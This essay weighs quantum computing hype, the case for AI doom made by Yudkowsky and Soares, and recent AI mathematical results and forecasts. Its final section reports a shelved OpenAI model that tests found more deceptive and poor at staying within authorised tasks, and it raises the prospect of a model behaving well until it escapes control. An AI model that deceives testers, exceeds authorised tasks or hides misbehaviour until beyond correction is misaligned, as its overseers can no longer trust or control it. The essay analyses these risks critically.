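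Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. It matters because RSA, a widely used form of encryption, is secure only as long as nobody can factor very large numbers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum method for doing so. It works by looking for a repeating pattern, as a small case shows:

1. To factor 15, take the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on) and keep only the remainder after dividing each by 15.
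2. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1. The pattern repeats every four steps.
3. Halve the four and raise 2 to that power, which gives 4.
4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15.

When a number is hundreds of digits long, the pattern is too long for an ordinary computer to find by any known method, while a quantum computer would find it quickly. But researchers have run the method only on tiny numbers such as 15. Gutmann and Neuhaus matched such records by using a dog that barked three times, since 3 is a factor of both 15 and 21.

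They also made fun of demonstrations that used large numbers chosen to be easy to factor. When two primes differ by only 2, for example, adding 1 to their product gives a perfect square. Adding 1 to 10,403 gives 10,404, which is 102 squared, so the factors are 101 and 103. An old home computer can factor such numbers this way even when they are extremely long. The mockery is fair when aimed at anyone who has advertised such a result as progress towards breaking encryption.

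It is less fair to quantum computing, because factoring is a poor measure of progress at this stage. In *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, a discussion posted by A_D_E_P_T, the commenter Strilanc explained that factoring reveals little about fault tolerance, the ability to keep calculating correctly when individual parts fail. If each operation goes wrong once in a thousand times, a calculation of 1,000 operations finishes without an error about 37 percent of the time, but one of 10,000 operations does so only about once in 22,000 attempts. Breaking RSA would take billions of operations. A machine without fault tolerance can factor almost nothing, however much its parts improve, but once it has fault tolerance, the size of the numbers it can factor could rise very fast.

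Engineers pursue fault tolerance by spreading the information in one reliable "logical" qubit over many unreliable physical ones. This helps only if the physical error rate is below a threshold. Above it, the extra qubits introduce more errors than they correct. In 2024 Google reported a chip that operated below the threshold. Its researchers enlarged the code twice, and the logical error rate roughly halved each time. The experiment used a single logical qubit as a memory, which is far from a useful computer, but it would not have produced this result if the physics of error correction were nonsense.

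Theorists have also been lowering their estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break RSA encryption. According to The Quantum Insider's *TQI's Top Quantum Research Stories of 2025* (2025), the researcher Craig Gidney cut an estimate from about 20 million noisy qubits in 2019 to fewer than a million. Today's programmable machines have roughly hundreds of qubits, so they would still need a thousand times as many or more.

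The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a longtime critic of quantum hype, lost patience in 2026 with people who ask whether 15 is still the largest number a quantum computer has factored. In *Before we start on quantum*, he compared them to someone who dismissed the Manhattan Project in 1944 because it had not yet produced even a tiny nuclear explosion, or GPT in 2020 because it could not do elementary-school mathematics. He asked sceptics to engage directly with error correction and, if they think it will stop working beyond some scale, to explain why.

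All of Aaronson's examples are projects that succeeded, and supporters of a hopeless project could have used the same defence. The Manhattan Project differed from a hopeless one because physicists achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in 1942, well before they had a bomb. Google's falling error rate is similar evidence, though on a small scale and with more engineering still to do.

Aaronson concedes a good deal to Locklin about the industry. In *QC ethics and hype* he complained that many of the companies making "wildly overhyped claims" were recognised leaders of the field that employed excellent researchers. In a post in *Archive for the ‘Quantum’ Category*, he wrote that scalable fault tolerance was still in the future and usefulness still in question. The only thing he regards as settled for practical purposes is quantum advantage, meaning a quantum machine can beat ordinary ones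 at some task. Quantum Frontiers' *What is next in quantum advantage?* agrees that quantum computers have achieved this, but calls them "nowhere near" useful for problems in chemistry or the physics of materials, which it considers their most promising applications.

So Locklin's mockery of quantum computing's salesmen is justified, but his claim that the whole field is obviously bogus is much weaker. That claim will look prescient if the logical error rate stops falling as engineers add qubits. But if they can keep about a thousand logical qubits running through billions of operations, a quantum computer will be able to factor large numbers. Quantum computing is also a poor guide to AI, because LLMs already do work that people pay for.

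## Why does Locklin reject AI doom, and what do language models do to the argument?

LLMs already do useful work, so they have become the main evidence in arguments over both AI hype and AI doom. The best-known case for doom is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky helped to found. They think everyone would die if people used anything like today's methods to build superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work.

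### The argument for doom

The argument for doom starts with capability. The human brain evolved under tight limits on size and energy, so there is no obvious reason why a machine could not do better. AI may also help to improve itself, an idea that *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* attributes to the mathematician I. J. Good and to Yudkowsky. On this view, once machines do the research, progress runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and reaches superintelligence before meeting any physical limit. The case for doom could survive without this kind of self-improvement, but people would have less warning if it happens.

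The other part of the argument concerns goals, which engineers do not write into an LLM. They adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well in training, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that many different goals could produce the same good scores. A common objection is that a superintelligence would understand what its makers meant. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten answered that understanding a goal is different from caring about it. Evolution selected humans for leaving surviving children, and people know this, but hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. Yudkowsky uses the same example.

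Such an AI would not need to hate anyone. *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, by the writer Cal Newport, describes an interview in which Yudkowsky compared humanity to ants whose heap is in the way of a skyscraper, though the builders have nothing against them.

The evolution example shows that a process can select for one thing and produce a capable mind that wants another. It gives little evidence of how often this would happen with AI. Developers can question a model, or test it in a laboratory and start again, which evolution could not do with people.

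### Objections to the people

Locklin's essays often mix attacks on an idea with attacks on the people who hold it, and the two are easy to confuse in this debate. Yudkowsky is self-taught and the central figure among the rationalists, the community around his writings and the website LessWrong. A critical profile in the New Statesman (2025) mentions his Harry Potter novel of more than 660,000 words. According to the profile, he was first delighted at the prospect of superhuman intelligence, then believed that people could align a dangerous AI with human values, and lately has come to expect doom.

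None of this would refute the argument, even if every detail were damning. Locklin writes about many subjects as an amateur, so he can't reasonably insist on credentials. Yudkowsky also deserves some credit for changing his mind, since he gave up a belief he had enjoyed.

His forecasting record is more relevant. A *Guardian* review, which Currier (2025) reposted, says Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Locklin, who was sceptical about molecular nanotechnology, did much better on that question. Yudkowsky's failed prediction is a good reason to discount his confidence, particularly in a claim as strong as the book's title. But it doesn't affect any step of the argument that other people can check.

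Something similar applies to group behaviour, the subject of Locklin's lists of "group madness". If a hundred people took their fear of AI from the same website, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions. The post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* warns against inferring too much from Yudkowsky's expectation of doom in particular, and adds that excessive pessimism can make people neglect other risks. Its writer still considers misaligned AI an extremely serious danger and notes that many other experts are very concerned. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning.

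The rationalists don't all agree either. LessWrong published *A Bear Case*, which makes sceptical predictions about AI progress. A commenter on the post recalled that when LLMs appeared, most people dismissed them for making the reasoning mistakes of a three-year-old, while LessWrong readers were astonished that a machine could make such mistakes at all. The commenter was praising his own side, but on this point it had judged better than Locklin had with his comparison to a web browser in 1492.

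### Objections to the argument

The argument for AI doom would fail if nobody could build superintelligence, if greater intelligence did not bring enough power to be dangerous, or if developers could reliably control their systems' goals. Locklin's writing on other technologies could be used to support the first objection. He complained that nanotechnology had no results and that Japan's Fifth Generation project had no list of smaller problems to solve. He was not writing about Yudkowsky's book, but both complaints easily apply to superintelligence, since nobody has a working one or a list of the smaller problems to solve to build it.

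If superintelligence were impossible, that would settle the matter, but the lack of a parts list is much weaker evidence, as LLMs have shown. Yudkowsky and Soares share Locklin's opinion that engineers do not really understand neural networks. He took the absence of a unifying theory as a sign of an immature field, whereas they take it as a reason for alarm, since people who don't understand how a system works can't be sure what it will do once it is more capable than they are. Locklin's complaint is one of their premises, so it cannot refute them, however accurate it is.

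Others object that the doomers overrate intelligence. A commenter at Understanding AI cited Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. At 30 frames a second, the apple falls about 1.1 centimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second, which is enough to estimate its acceleration. But Newton's and Einstein's predictions for a falling apple differ by only about one part in a billion, far less than a webcam can detect. A brilliant mind might think of relativity, but it would need other measurements, such as those of Mercury's orbit, to have any reason to prefer it to Newton's theory.

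This matters for doom because an AI that wanted to design a weapon or a better chip would often have to run experiments, which take time and might attract attention. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI connected to the internet could pay or persuade people to do physical work for it. So the weakness of today's robots is only a partial protection, and the need for experiments would do more to slow such an AI than to stop it.

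Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument and no single text that unites it. Their company, Mechanize, is working to automate jobs, and critics had told them their work would destroy the world. One reader replied that they were wrong to count only empirical evidence, because an argument can also be sound on logical grounds.

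Both sides have a point. Nobody can test a prediction of human extinction by waiting for it. But logic alone isn't enough to work out how likely a trained system is to acquire a dangerous goal, and defenders can predict what should happen before any extinction. They might predict, for instance, that more capable models will deceive their testers more often, or that AI will make AI research much faster. If neither happened as models improved, the argument would be much weaker.

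### Locklin's response to language models

Locklin was sceptical about AI well before LLMs. Pollack put artificial intelligence first in a list of promised technologies that had never arrived, and credited Locklin with being right about them. Locklin praised two of the methods behind LLMs in 2014, but by 2020 he was calling most commercial AI "man amplified".

ChatGPT then drew worldwide attention to LLMs, but Locklin did not make them his main subject. In late September 2025, the eight newest posts on his Substack went back to the start of June, and none had AI in its title. His jibe about an "AI hypewagon" came that December.

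The jibe shows that after three years of LLMs, Locklin still disliked the way people promote AI. It isn't evidence that he changed his mind, but it commits him to little, since a programmer who uses an LLM every day could also complain about a hypewagon. His earlier claims are easier to test because they concern what machines can do and how much human help they need.

### Capability and practical value

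The strongest evidence against Locklin comes from mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs. Squashing the square until one diagonal is also one unit long gives five. Erdős conjectured that for *n* points, the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. More exactly, for any ε above zero, however small, it should stay below *n* to the power 1 + ε once *n* is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, as The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

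In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the main open questions in theoretical computer science. The conjecture concerns how close a fast program can get to the best answer when finding the best answer is too hard. One example is dividing the members of a large network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8 percent of the best possible number of links. The new proof implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is as hard as finding the best division. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, found a completely new construction in the proof.

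"Man amplified" is a poor description of these results, because people chose the problems but the models supplied the ideas that experts had lacked for years or decades. OpenAI also released the October proof in a form that the program Lean can check, so much of the supervision no longer needs a person. Mathematics suits AI unusually well, though, because a proof is either valid or not, while few office tasks have an answer that a program can check.

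A sceptic can still set a fair test in advance. The physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons announced, half in jest, that AI would count only when it reached his field, and he named some of the field's longstanding problems. People at Anthropic read the post and took on one of them. A month later the physicist published a follow-up headed "It Got to My Field". Locklin has given his readers no comparable test for LLMs, so it is harder to tell whether he is right or wrong.

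Practical value is a better subject for his scepticism. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, discussed a trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. METR had 16 experienced developers do tasks from their own software projects, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Afterwards the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20 percent, but it had increased it by 19 percent. Willison suspected that the tools take longer to master than most people expect. The trial was small and dates from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current tools, but it still gives a reason not to rely on what users say about their own productivity.

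Demirer, Musolff and Yang later found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan (2026) in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise to match.

A bottleneck could produce a gap of this size. Suppose that writing code takes 36 percent of the time behind a release, and that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast (a 180 percent increase). The other 64 percent, such as deciding what to build and testing it, takes as long as before. A release then takes 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8, or about 77 percent of the original time, so a team can make 30 percent more releases. A salesman could truthfully advertise the 180 percent increase in coding speed to a customer who will get only 30 percent more releases. The 36 and 64 percent shares are invented to fit the result, and firms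 may also have used some of the extra code to make each release better.

The same arithmetic limits self-improvement. If AI could do 36 percent of AI research instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go only about 1.6 times as fast. The explosive progress that Good and Yudkowsky described would require AI to take over nearly all the steps, including choosing experiments, and the experiments could not take too long.

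### Timing

Forecasters disagree greatly about when that might happen. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development substantially. They give AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

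The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reported much later dates from a panel it polled in April and May. It asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it does so this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record in forecasting contests, said 2047.

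The panel's milestone is if anything easier to reach, so the disagreement is wider than the dates suggest. Some of it may arise because the panel answered before the summer and autumn of 2026. The AI Futures Project also relied mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, which is weak evidence for a forecast about the whole world. The project moved its dates sharply in a single update. This shows a willingness to learn from new evidence, but anyone planning around its forecasts should expect them to move again.

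Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether AGI would transform society are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history of technology, more than about the machines. That fits Locklin well, since he came to AI already convinced that most great inventions were in the past. It fits the forecasts for 2027 less well, because they will soon prove right or wrong.

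### Why capable AI does not prove doom

The mathematical results are a serious problem for sceptics who reject doom because they think AI is mostly hype. A machine that settles famous open questions may be overpriced, but calling it a trick is no longer plausible. Superintelligence also looks less remote than it did in 2019. The rest of the argument for doom needs separate evidence, as a simple calculation shows.

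Suppose someone gives a 30 percent chance that people build superintelligence this century, a 50 percent chance that it would then pursue seriously unintended goals, and a 40 percent chance that people would then fail to stop it. Multiplying the three gives a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. If the year's results persuade this person to raise the first figure to 90 percent, the risk triples to 18 percent. That is alarming, but far from the near-certainty in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Near-certainty would require the second and third figures to be close to 100 percent too, and proofs in geometry are not evidence about either.

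In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in internal tests of alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a newspaper account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

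This supports the claim that developers do not reliably get the behaviour they want, even when they have strong commercial reasons to, and a sceptic can no longer call that speculation. But deceiving a tester is far from having a lasting goal that conflicts with human survival, and the company found the problem before release. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a more capable model might behave perfectly until its makers could no longer control it. It is now more useful for a sceptic to ask whether tests will keep working on such a model than whether AI is really intelligent.
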